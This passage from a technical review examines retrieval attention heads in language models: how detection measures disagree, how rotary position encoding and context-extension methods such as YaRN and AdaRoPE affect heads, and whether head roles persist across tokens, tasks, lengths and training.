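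| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy score and contrastive score | 64 | 30 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QRscore and contrastive score | 8 | 3 | under 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QRscore and contrastive score | 64 | 53 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | LOCOS and patching | 10 | 2 | under 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | LOCOS and patching | 10 | 3 | under 1 |
| Four image models | Pointers and writers | 100 | 35–47 | 9 |

Random variation in the detection data explains little of the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues computed QRscore on three separate sets of 128 questions, any two lists of 64 heads had 50 to 57 in common. Tran and colleagues selected eight heads using each of two draws of 1,000 questions, and an average of 7.3 heads were the same. Each measure picks fairly consistent heads across samples, so the lists differ mainly because the measures differ. Bayram also found that two detectors had only 22% of heads in common in Qwen2.5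 and 47% in OLMo-2.

In Llama, the top eight heads by copy score and the top eight by contrastive score have none in common, but every other overlap in the table is well above chance. The Llama lists also agree more as they get longer. The measures pick out roughly the same few per cent of heads as related to retrieval, but rank them differently. This is a practical problem because many applications use only the top-ranked heads. *DySCO* (2026), for instance, builds a decoding method on QR heads.

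The heads may also do different parts of one job. Tran and colleagues' top eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B are in layers 8 to 14 of 32, while the top LOCOS heads in the Qwen3 models are in the last quarter of layers. Heads in the middle layers might locate the passage while the model reads the question, and later heads might turn that passage into an answer. Testing this would require computing QRscore and LOCOS in the same model and disabling each group of heads at different stages. Gema and colleagues did not include QR heads in their comparison.

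### What "this head retrieves" has to specify

A head can rank high on one measure of retrieval and low on another. Anyone who claims that a head retrieves therefore has to specify which measure they used and whether it applies when the model reads the question or when it writes the answer.

It also needs to specify the model, the task, the kind of distractors and the range of text lengths, since a head that finds a single needle may not tell near-duplicates apart. If the evidence is an ablation, the number of heads disabled together matters as much as the result. A claim that 50 heads retrieve is about the group, and it can be true even if the model could still retrieve without any one of them.

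LOCOS ranks heads by how strongly what they read from the needle pushes the model towards the answer. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads lowers ROUGE-L on NoLiMa questions from 0.401 to zero, while disabling 50 random heads barely changes it. The ranking comes from texts of at most 5,000 tokens, so extending the claim to longer texts would take a new measurement.

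## How position encoding limits heads at long range

Dilution lowers a token's attention weight even when its score stays the same. In most models the score also changes with distance, because rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates the query and the key by angles that depend on their positions before the head compares them. Some parts of these vectors rotate too fast to match content across thousands of tokens, and others rotate too slowly to tell neighbouring tokens apart. Heads with different functions use different parts, so a single adjustment for longer texts may not suit them all.

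### Fast and slow pairs

RoPE splits a query or key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs. At each new position, the arrow of pair n turns by a further angle

θₙ = b^(−2n/128), for n = 0 to 63

where b is a fixed number called the base. For a query and a key that are m tokens apart, only the difference between their rotations matters:

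score = (1/√128) · Σₙ |qₙ| |kₙ| cos(φₙ + m·θₙ)

Here φₙ is the angle between the two arrows before any rotation. A pair adds most to the score when its arrows line up after rotation and lowers the score when they point in opposite directions.

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) defines a pair's wavelength as the number of tokens it needs for one full turn, which equals 2π/θₙ. The table gives wavelengths for two common bases.

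| Pair | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (fastest) | 6 | 6 |
| 17th | 63 | 167 |
| 33rd | 628 | 4,443 |
| 49th | 6,283 | 118,000 |
| 64th (slowest) | 54,000 | 2.6 million |

Suppose the slowest pair's arrows for the ferry question and the token "6:40" point in the same direction before rotation. With a base of 10,000, the pair adds nothing to the score at a distance of about 13,600 tokens, and at 27,200 it lowers the score by as much as it would raise it with no rotation. With a base of 500,000, the arrows are only 7 degrees apart at 50,000 tokens, and the pair keeps 99% of its contribution.

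The fastest pair rotates by 57 degrees per token and makes almost 8,000 full turns over the same distance. Its contribution depends on the exact number of tokens between the two being compared, so it can't help a head that has to find a departure time wherever it appears.

### Raising the base and rescaling

Llama 3 accepts 128,000 tokens and uses a base of 500,000. With a base of 10,000, its slowest pair would make more than two full turns over that length. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, think a larger base helps because it prevents this. They found that scores decayed with distance when every query and key was the same vector, but with random vectors the average score was zero at every distance. This counts against the usual explanation that RoPE makes scores decay with distance and a larger base slows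 the decay.

Extending a trained model to longer texts also causes a problem, because they produce rotations that didn't occur in training. Llama 2 was trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens with a base of 10,000, and at that length the 18 slowest of its 64 dimension pairs don't complete a full turn.

The simplest remedy, position interpolation, divides all positions by s, the factor by which the text grows. This keeps the rotations within the range used in training but also slows the fast pairs. With s = 16, the fastest pair turns by only 3.6 degrees per token, so neighbouring tokens become harder to distinguish. According to Peng and colleagues, earlier attempts reached about s = 8 before the output got worse, even with further training. Raising the base instead slows the slow pairs most and hardly affects the fast ones, but developers must find the right value by trial and error.

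YaRN treats each pair according to r, the number of turns it makes within the original training length. For Llama models, Peng and colleagues recommend the following rule:

- If r is above 32, leave the pair alone. This covers the 21 fastest pairs in Llama 2.
- If r is below 1, slow the pair by the full factor s. This covers the 18 slowest.
- For the 25 pairs in between, use a weighted mixture of the two speeds.

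YaRN also multiplies every attention score by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is 1.63 for s = 16. This sharpens attention in all heads alike. With these changes, Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's context window sixteenfold with only 400 training steps on texts of 64,000 tokens. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that YaRN has worked in many models but that its score multiplier still needs tuning.

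### Matching content and tracking position

Barbero and colleagues measured how long the query and key arrows of each pair are in Gemma 7B, since a pair with short arrows can't affect the score much. On average, the slowest pairs had by far the longest arrows. Unusually, two of the 16 heads in the first layer used the fastest pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever those tokens are.

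A previous-token head can work with almost no information about content. Its keys all point in the same direction, and its query points in that direction turned back by one step. After rotation, the query lines up only with the key just before it. In the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, the next key is 57 degrees off. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head without position encoding can't single out the previous token this way, because it gives identical tokens the same score wherever they are.

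Slow pairs suit heads that match content because they rotate too little to change the score much. Barbero and colleagues therefore tried removing the rotation from the slowest quarter of pairs in a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.441, compared with 4.463 for ordinary RoPE, 4.449 for RoPE with a base of 500,000 and 4.859 with no rotation. The improvement is tiny, and they tested only at a length of 8,000 tokens, where slow pairs have not yet turned far.

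In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) measured whether a head is positional or symbolic by swapping two blocks of text and checking where its attention goes. The head is positional if its attention stays in the same places and symbolic if its attention follows the swapped text. They proved that a head can be fully both only if it spreads its attention evenly.

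In a small Gemma 2 model that read 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", early layers were more positional and later layers more symbolic. Slow-frequency pairs behaved symbolically and faster ones positionally. The very fastest pairs looked almost even, which seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' previous-token head. But the measure averages attention over whole blocks, so a pattern that repeats every six tokens would probably average out.

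They also trained one-layer models with a single frequency. When that frequency was too slow for looking up a token by its position, accuracy was lowest for positions in the middle, so a badly chosen frequency can also produce a U-shaped curve. When it was too fast for looking up a token by its content, accuracy was highest in the middle. These models are too simple to show how much a badly chosen frequency contributes to the U-shaped curve in real models.

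### Why positional heads fail sooner

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, tested whether positional or symbolic heads work better on longer text. They trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two similar puzzles. Each number in the first puzzle is the number of places to jump back, while each letter in the second identifies the item to jump to. They then lengthened the input with extra items that did not affect the answer.

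The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy at lengths up to 850, which is 53 times its training length. The number model barely worked beyond its training length.

Geometry explains much of the difference. To find any of n positions with a single pair, a head needs n different directions on one circle, so neighbouring directions are at most 2π/n apart. With arrows of length one, the right position then leads its neighbour by at most

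1 − cos(2π/n) ≈ 2π²/n²

For a head that picks out a position, the target's score lead over its neighbours is at most about 0.002 for 100 positions, and it falls a hundredfold each time the text gets ten times longer. A head that matches letters needs only one direction per letter, however long the text is. Slow rotation gradually reduces its lead, and without rotation the lead would not shrink at all. Dilution would still affect both kinds of head. The bound applies to a single rotating pair of dimensions. A head with 64 pairs could combine fast and slow ones like the hands of a clock, so real heads can probably distinguish positions better than the bound suggests.

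The researchers also gave one-jump versions of the puzzles to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning switched off. With 100 items, all three scored below 10% on the number puzzle and above 65% on the letter puzzle. This fits the theory, but the test measured only the models' answers, and a model might fail to count back 37 places for reasons unrelated to RoPE.

In a head that uses both fast and slow pairs, ranking keys consistently over long distances conflicts with distinguishing nearby positions. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) describes this trade-off mathematically. In its example, the key "France" should score higher than the key "chair" for the query "country". Over long distances, the fast pairs add close to random noise with an average of zero. If the slow pairs give "France" a lead of 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, "chair"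 scores higher at about 7% of distances. Weakening the fast pairs prevents these reversals, but then moving a key by one token hardly changes its score.

As the text grows, more pairs make enough turns to behave like noise. Wu, Du and Peng proved that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given comparison between two keys can't avoid both problems. The proof covers only one comparison in one head, so a model can get around the limit by having some heads match content and others track position.

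They also looked for signs of the two problems in 49 long-context task settings. The main problem was reversals in reasoning tasks and weak sensitivity to neighbouring positions in retrieval tasks. Strengthening or weakening the fast pairs, without further training, raised accuracy by up to 20 points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B, though typical gains are likely to be smaller.

### Zeroing the slow dimensions of retrieval heads

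If retrieval heads match content, they should need their slow pairs more than their fast ones. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested this with the 20-document task from *Lost in the Middle*. They picked heads that gave more than half their attention to the documents and instructions (excluding the first token) while the model processed the question and answer. They then masked some of the 128 dimensions in those heads. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in per cent by position of the answer document.

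| Dimensions masked | 1st of 20 | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| 32 fastest | 59.5 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| 16 slowest | 13.8 | 17.3 | 52.0 |
| 32 slowest | 4.1 | 5.3 | 36.2 |

Masking the 16 slowest dimensions made the model fail when the answer was in a distant document but did no harm when it was in the last document, next to the question. This pattern was weaker in OLMo-2. In Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was.

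Chiang and Yogatama did not mask random dimensions or the same dimensions in other heads. Bayram added both controls, using a needle test in which the model had to return a random five-character passphrase exactly. Bayram had already shown, by ablating whole heads, that OLMo-2 can't pass this test without its retrieval heads.

Zeroing 16 dimensions in any single head had no effect, so Bayram changed the 30 highest-scoring retrieval heads in OLMo-2 together. The texts were 4,096 tokens long.

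| Dimensions zeroed per head | Slowest dimensions | Random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Zeroing 32 slow dimensions lowered accuracy from 100% to about 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. Zeroing random dimensions did serious damage only when they made up half of the head, which would also include about half of the slow dimensions.

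Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect, nor did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers. Zeroing the 16 dimensions with the largest query weights was also harmless, so the size of a dimension's query weights is a poor guide to its importance for retrieval.

The wavelengths of the slow dimensions are more consistent with content matching than with Bayram's description of them as encoding long-range position. OLMo-2 has a base of 500,000, so its 16 slowest pairs have wavelengths of at least 118,000 tokens. The needle was in the middle of the text, about 2,000 tokens from the question. These pairs turn by 6 degrees at most over that distance, so they give the head almost no information about where the needle is.

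Qwen2.5-7B was more sensitive. Its accuracy fell to an average of 31% when Bayram zeroed 16 slow dimensions in 30 heads. The same change raised perplexity on ordinary text by about 10%, compared with 0.9% in OLMo-2, so Qwen evidently uses the slow dimensions for more than retrieval. In one run at each text length, accuracy was 28% at 4,096 tokens and 22% at 8,192. This is consistent with slow dimensions being needed more at longer range, but it is weak evidence about what happens at 100,000 tokens.

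The effect of zeroing slow dimensions also depends on how many heads are changed. In Mistral-7B, zeroing them in 31% of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by half a point, while zeroing them in all the retrieval heads lowered it by 69 points. An experiment that changes a fixed number of heads can therefore miss a large effect.

### Checking the choice of heads

Bayram's main method checks whether a head's largest attention weight falls on the needle when the answer begins. A stricter method feeds the model the correct answer and measures how the head attends to the needle from each answer token. Bayram repeated the experiment with heads chosen by the stricter method, changing half of the retrieval heads in each model.

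In Qwen2.5-7B, only 14% of the heads on either list were on both, yet accuracy fell by 92.5 points with the first list and 100 with the second. Slow dimensions therefore matter with both ways of choosing heads.

The results for Mistral were less reassuring. With the first method of identifying retrieval heads, changing those heads lowered accuracy by 20.5 points, but changing other heads as a control lowered it by about twice as much, and in a separate run reduced it to zero. The first method had evidently missed heads that mattered. With the stricter method, changing the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to zero and changing the control heads did not lower it, but Bayram ran this test only once. Any claim that the effect is limited to retrieval heads therefore depends on how accurately the method identifies them.

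### Does a larger base leave fewer retrieval heads?

Bayram also asked whether raising the base prevents retrieval heads from forming.

| Model | Base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The model with the smallest base has the fewest retrieval heads, the opposite of what this hypothesis predicts. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base, as Bayram acknowledges, because no two of these models differ only in their base. The two Llama models also differ in their training data, tokenizers and whether heads share keys and values. OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 have the same base, yet one has nearly twice as many retrieval heads as the other, so other factors clearly matter. Isolating the effect of the base would require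 training otherwise identical models with different bases.

In saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of training, the number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion training tokens, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449. But Bayram found only 81 to 95 in the finished model in other runs. The count depends on the text lengths and threshold used to find the heads, so the sudden rise is hard to interpret.

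### Frequencies and scaling for each head

YaRN protects previous-token heads to some extent, because it leaves the fastest pairs alone. But it gives all heads the same frequencies and the same score multiplier, even though they need different things as the text grows. *AdaRoPE* illustrates this with a head's effective length, roughly the number of tokens that share its attention:

effective length = 1 / Σⱼ weightⱼ²

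The effective length is 1,000 for a head that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens and 1 for a head that puts all its weight on a single token. Because the largest weights dominate the measure, a head that gives half of its weight to one token has an effective length of at most about 4, even if it spreads the other half over 50,000 tokens.

In Llama-3-8B, the effective length of head 13 in layer 0 was a few hundred tokens and grew roughly in proportion to the text's length. For head 17 in layer 29, it stayed between about 1 and 2 tokens. *AdaRoPE* calls the second head highly localised, but effective length measures how many tokens a head attends to, not where they are. A head that always attended to the attention sink, or always retrieved a single distant token, would give the same result.

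The paper argues that a head that gathers information from the whole text should spread its attention further as the text grows, while a retrieval head needs increasingly strong scaling to stay on one token. AdaRoPE therefore lets each head learn its own score multiplier:

multiplier = (1/τ) · [ln(1 + max(L, L₀)/L₀)]^γ

L is the current length, L₀ is a reference length, and the head learns τ and γ. If γ is zero, the multiplier doesn't change with length. In models trained from scratch, γ averaged about 0.1 in most layers, so the scores increase by only about 12% when the text grows from L₀ to 8L₀.

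The method also replaces RoPE's fixed frequencies with learned ones. Heads that share keys must also share frequencies, so each group of four heads in Llama-3-8B shares one set. In the models trained from scratch, deeper layers learned lower frequencies on average, which fits the finding that later layers are more symbolic.

The researchers extended Llama-3-8B's context window from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens in two experiments. In the first, they left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the new frequencies and multipliers, using 100 texts from a collection of books. In the second, they also trained small additions to the weights, using 600 million tokens. The table gives scores on the RULER benchmark.

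| Method | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN, weights unchanged | 75.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| AdaRoPE, weights unchanged | 82.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 51.9 |
| YaRN, after training | 83.3 | 80.2 | 73.8 | 61.6 |
| AdaRoPE, after training | 84.0 | 82.9 | 76.0 | 69.1 |

The gap of 39 points at 64,000 tokens overstates the benefit of treating heads differently, because AdaRoPE had been trained on 100 long texts, whereas YaRN used a fixed formula with no training. When both were trained on the same number of tokens, the gap was 7.5 points.

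In an experiment with SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the full method, which lets heads have different frequencies, scored 31.1 at 64,000 tokens after training. When all heads shared one set of learned frequencies, the score was 25.5, about the same as YaRN's 25.1. So in this small model, learning the frequencies helped at that length only when they could differ between heads.

The gain in Llama-3-8B also depended on the order of training. AdaRoPE scored 69.1 when the researchers adjusted the frequencies and multipliers first, then trained them together with the additions to the weights. When they trained everything together from the start, it scored 61.6 at 64,000 tokens, the same as YaRN.

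## Whether heads keep their roles as length and task change

Giving each head its own treatment makes sense only if the head keeps its role. Researchers usually identify that role by averaging the head's behaviour over many short tests, then assume it holds for other tokens, other tasks and much longer texts. There is fairly good evidence that heads keep their roles from token to token and between similar tasks. There is little evidence that they keep them as text gets longer, because hardly anyone has ranked one model's heads at several lengths and compared the rankings.

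### From one token to the next

Lin and colleagues scored heads at every token a model generated, instead of averaging over whole answers. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random string, which no model could have learned in training. They counted a head as active at a step if it copied the token generated at that step, the same test Wu and colleagues used for their copy score.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at each step, and 238 were active at least once. The active set changed quickly. Lin and colleagues found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.28 between consecutive steps (the number of heads active in both steps divided by the number active in at least one). For two sets of 13, that means about six heads in common.

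Lin and colleagues then tested whether the active heads matter. At each step they ran the model once to find the active heads, discarded the token, disabled those heads and ran the step again. The model failed the needle test almost completely. Disabling random heads, or a similar number of the top heads from a fixed ranking, did much less damage. When they disabled five or more active heads, four to seven heads from the fixed top 20 became active in their place, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero with 20 heads disabled.

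Lin and colleagues conclude that fixed retrieval heads can't replace the active ones, but their comparison is biased towards that conclusion. Their procedure switches off exactly the heads that have just found the right token, while switching off a fixed list of 13 leaves some of those heads running at most steps. The result is good evidence that the active heads do the copying, but it doesn't show that they come from outside a fixed group.

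### How large the pool of active heads is

To test for a fixed group of heads, Lin and colleagues compared the active heads in Llama-3.1-8B with lists of the top heads by average score. The Jaccard similarity was 0.35 for the top 20, 0.21 for the top 50 and 0.12 for the top 100. They take this decline as evidence that the active heads are not just rotating within a slightly larger pool, but the arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion.

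Let A be the set of active heads at one step and S the list of 100. Then

J = |A ∩ S| / |A ∪ S|

The denominator is at least 100 because it includes the whole list. Even if all 13 active heads are on the list, J is only 13/100, or 0.13, so the reported 0.1236 is close to the maximum. Once a list contains most of the active heads, making it longer has to lower J.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the overlap. The denominator is never below 100, so the number of active heads on the list is at least 100 × J at every step, and the average number is at least 100 times the average J. The table gives this limit for all five models in the paper's appendix.

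| Model | Active heads per step | Jaccard similarity with top 100 | Active heads on the list | Share on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | 0.1236 | at least 12.36 | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | 0.0964 | at least 9.64 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 0.1799 | at least 17.99 | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | 0.0612 | at least 6.12 | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 0.0606 | at least 6.06 | 99% |

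This calculation assumes that both averages cover the same steps. Because it uses averages, individual steps could still have had many active heads that were not on the list. Overall, about 90% or more of the copying came from 100 heads, or 6% to 15% of the heads in these models.

The 238 heads in Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this. At least 138 of them were off the list, but together those heads accounted for at most 0.61 active heads per step, so each was active in fewer than one step in 200 on average.

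So the active heads seem to rotate within a fixed pool, but that pool is much larger than 20 heads. The same formula guarantees only 7 of the 13 active heads for the top 20, and 10.5 for the top 50. A method that uses a very short list will therefore miss active heads at many steps.

Lin and colleagues applied this to question answering on HotpotQA, letting the model see only the passages that five chosen heads attended to. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the heads afresh at each retrieval gave exact answers to 45.6% of questions, compared with 39.8% for a fixed five and 27.2% for random heads. In Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better, and in the other three models the fresh and fixed choices differed by less than two points. With ten heads instead of five, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 28% however the heads were chosen, so the advantage depends on the number of heads as well as the model.

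### Heads that switch with the query

In *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) examined whether heads attend to distant text. They defined a local window as the first 16 tokens, which include the attention sink, and the most recent 112. For a given query, a head is local if it puts at least 60% of its attention weight in that window, and long-context otherwise.

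In Llama-3-8B, some heads were local for more than 95% of queries, others were long-context for more than half, and a third group switched between the two. Donhauser and colleagues tested whether the model could still do its tasks when local heads were restricted to their window. With one permanent label per head, they could restrict up to 60% of heads without harm. When they relabelled the heads for every query, they could restrict up to 90% on average. These figures suggest that the remaining 40% of heads need distant text for only about a quarter of queries.

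This fits the threshold account of sinks, by which a retrieval head would look local between uses.

Relabelling by this rule requires every attention score, so it saves no computation. Donhauser and colleagues therefore built a predictor, QAdA, which estimates the distant tokens' part of the softmax denominator without computing their scores one by one:

distant total ≈ T · exp(μ + σ²/2)

T is the number of distant tokens, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of their scores. The predictor gets both from the query and from the stored mean and covariance of the keys. The formula would be exact on average if the scores followed a normal distribution. QAdA then labels the head local if

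local total / (local total + distant total) ≥ 0.6

Suppose there are 10,000 distant tokens whose scores have mean 0 and variance 1. The distant total is about 16,500, so the local total must reach about 24,700 for the head to count as local. A sink with a score of 10.1 would supply that alone. With 100,000 distant tokens, the sink would need a score of 12.4. A head can therefore change from local to long-context as the text grows, even if it gives each token the same score as before.

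The estimate of the distant total was typically off by a factor of about 1.5. This rarely matters, because the local and distant totals typically differed by a factor of 16 to 31. Donhauser and colleagues report that QAdA was always right about the half of heads that are most consistently local. They also report high accuracy for the heads that switch, but they show it in plots by group and give no overall figure. The margin is smaller for heads that often attend to distant text, where the estimate was off by a factor of about 2 and the totals differed by a factor of only about 4.

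The predictor can easily miss a single relevant fact. If "6:40" has a score of 15 among those 10,000 tokens, its exponential is about 200 times the estimated distant total. Yet it raises the mean score by only 0.0015 and the variance by about 0.02, so the prediction would barely change. Donhauser and colleagues acknowledge that such outliers can make the prediction wrong. QAdA still matched or beat permanent labels in nearly all their tests, which included a needle task.

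QAdA worked more reliably when its key statistics came from random words instead of the actual text. The query and the nearby tokens therefore seem to determine most of the switching, and the content of the distant text matters less. However, performance dropped sharply when the random text was longer than the actual text.

A head's label also depends on whether the question needs the text. When Donhauser and colleagues put a request to describe language models in a few sentences after a long text, nearly all heads outside the first layer became local. But as with the copying heads, the ranking stayed largely the same. When they ranked heads by how often they were local, the rankings correlated highly between tasks.

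### From task to task

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads chosen on one task matter for others. They built eight tasks that involve finding facts in 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to the securities regulator. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked query-focused heads separately for each task. They then disabled the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

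Within each model, disabling one task's heads generally hurt the other tasks too. Restoring those heads' original outputs recovered much or nearly all of the right answer's lost log-probability. Restoring the outputs of low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers did not.

The results were less consistent between models. Anand and colleagues compared how much damage disabling each task's heads did, and the results from one model explained only 2 to 15% of the variation in another's. For how much each task suffered, the figure was 18 to 59%. The models thus share some vulnerable tasks even though their head groups differ, but 18% is hardly better than 15%. The vulnerable tasks may also simply be the hardest ones.

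All eight tasks extract facts from the same kind of document, so broad transfer is not surprising. To compare tasks that differ more, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each task and calculated the cosine similarity between the heads' retrieval scores, where 1 means the same relative scores. In the citation task, the model had to give the numbers of the two documents that support a statement. Zhao and colleagues scored heads on that task twice, once for reading the document number and once for reading the supporting passage.

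| Heads compared | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact questions and three-fact questions | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| One-fact questions and document numbers | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Three-fact questions and document numbers | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| One-fact questions and supporting passages | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Three-fact questions and supporting passages | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Document numbers and supporting passages | 0.08 | 0.07 |

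Separate training could explain some of the differences between tasks, but it can't explain the last row, where both sets of scores are for the same task. There, the heads that copied the number were almost entirely different from those that read the passage. One task can need several kinds of reading, so "the heads for this task" is too coarse a description.

Work on learning from examples in the prompt shows a similar split. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads stay largely the same across datasets, as do task-recognition heads, which identify the kind of task the examples set, but the heads that learn how inputs map to answers vary substantially. In three Llama models, disabling the top 3% of task-recognition heads found on one sentiment dataset brought accuracy close to zero on three other datasets and lowered it less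 on two more.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether models use the same heads for written text and for text in pictures. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) reports a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 between the two groups of heads in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.13 in InternVL-8B, and calls the groups clearly distinct. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL the top 20 heads for each kind of text share 13 to 15, and that the full rankings correlate at 0.81 to 0.86.

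This disagreement is partly about what counts as a high overlap. Two equally long lists with a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 share about half of their heads. If each list held a few per cent of the model's heads, chance would produce far less overlap than that. The lower figure for InternVL means that its lists share only about a quarter of their heads, so the overlap probably does vary between models.

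Which heads retrieve a target may depend more on what the target is than on its format. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a string of digits engaged largely the same heads whether it appeared in audio or visual input, while a different kind of target engaged a partly different set.

### From short texts to long ones

The obvious test for length is to rank the heads of one model at, say, 4,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens with the same needles, and count how many heads the lists share. Published work comes close to this in a few places:

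- In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, heads chosen at 32,000 tokens remained useful at 128,000, but the lists themselves may differ.
- Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in one Llama 2 model that copied something in every test from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Their ranking averages over all those lengths.
- *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* reports that disabling the top 5% of heads disrupted retrieval from recordings of about 8,000 and 24,000 tokens.
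- Bayram repeated one experiment at 8,192 tokens after working at 4,096, in a single run.

Bertsch and colleagues couldn't have made much of such a comparison in OlmPool, because retrieval scores were very low in all 26 models.

These results make it likely that the strongest heads keep working up to tens of thousands of tokens. They provide much less evidence about lower-ranked heads or about lengths near a million tokens.

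There is also reason to expect the lists to change with length, at least for some measures. In an invented example, Head A gives the evidence a score of 12 and the sink 11, Head B gives them 16 and 16.5, and both give every other token 0. With 10,000 other tokens, Head A puts 70% of its weight on the evidence and Head B puts 38% there. With a million, Head A's share falls to 13% and Head B's only to 36%, so a ranking by attention weight would reverse.

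The copy score would not change, because it depends only on which token gets the largest weight. At both lengths, that token is the evidence for Head A and the sink for Head B. The copy score can therefore stay the same despite a large loss of attention, whereas the QRscore ranking can change even when each head still gives the most weight to the same token. Real heads react to length in very different ways, as the effective lengths in *AdaRoPE* show.

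The comparison would also need a baseline, since two samples of the same length don't give identical lists. Zhang and colleagues found 50 to 57 heads in common between lists of 64 made from different samples. If lists from a short and a long text shared only 30 heads, that would be a large change, but sharing 50 would be hardly any. Disabling the heads on each list at every length would show whether those that drop off still matter.

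### Training on longer texts

More is known about what happens to heads when developers extend a model's context window. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the window of Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with 200 billion tokens of training. They computed copy scores for its 1,024 heads at six points and compared the 30 highest-scoring heads at each point with those at the next.

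Over the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of the 30 heads stayed on the list, and in each of the four later stages, 28 or 29 did. Two such lists would share about one head by chance. The larger change at the start may come from the position encoding, since Liang and colleagues had raised the RoPE base from 500,000 to 2 million.

They conclude that pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve, and that the extra training strengthens those heads. The stage-by-stage figures support this less firmly than they seem to, because up to 13 of the original 30 heads could have left the list in total. We can be sure only that at least 17 were still on it at the end.

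There is clearer evidence that retrieval heads strengthened during training, as both their number and their average score rose. Liang and colleagues also fixed the distance between needle and question and added more text before the needle. Before the extra training, the model's certainty about the answer fell as they added text. Afterwards, it changed much less. Largely the same heads seem to have become better at handling more competing text, though this test measured only the answers.

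This study compares stages of training, not lengths of input. So does *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), which compares how each head ranks the tokens in the same 32,000- and 64,000-token texts before and after further training.

### How heads acquire their roles

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) offers a partial theoretical explanation of why roles settle early. It analyses a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which heads must find the one token that carries a signal among tokens of pure noise. All heads first learn the part of the signal common to every sequence. They later diverge in stages, as different heads pick up different features.

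Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, studied how much data heads need to specialise. They trained small BERT models, which predict masked words, on datasets of different sizes. Heads that track grammatical relations appeared abruptly once the dataset reached a certain range of sizes. In a solvable model they also studied, the change is a true phase transition, and heads need less data to learn strong features than weak ones.

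If language models behave similarly, heads would need many long texts to learn a role that helps only on long texts, but would learn copying early because it helps on short texts too. This would explain why extended models reuse their old retrieval heads. In the solvable model, heads trained on too little data can also develop different attention patterns just by fitting noise in the sample, so a distinctive pattern doesn't prove that a head has learned anything useful.

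Training the same design twice doesn't produce exactly the same heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each from different random starting points. Because head numbers are arbitrary, they compared each head with the most similar one in the same layer of every other copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the attention patterns was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, made the copies more alike.

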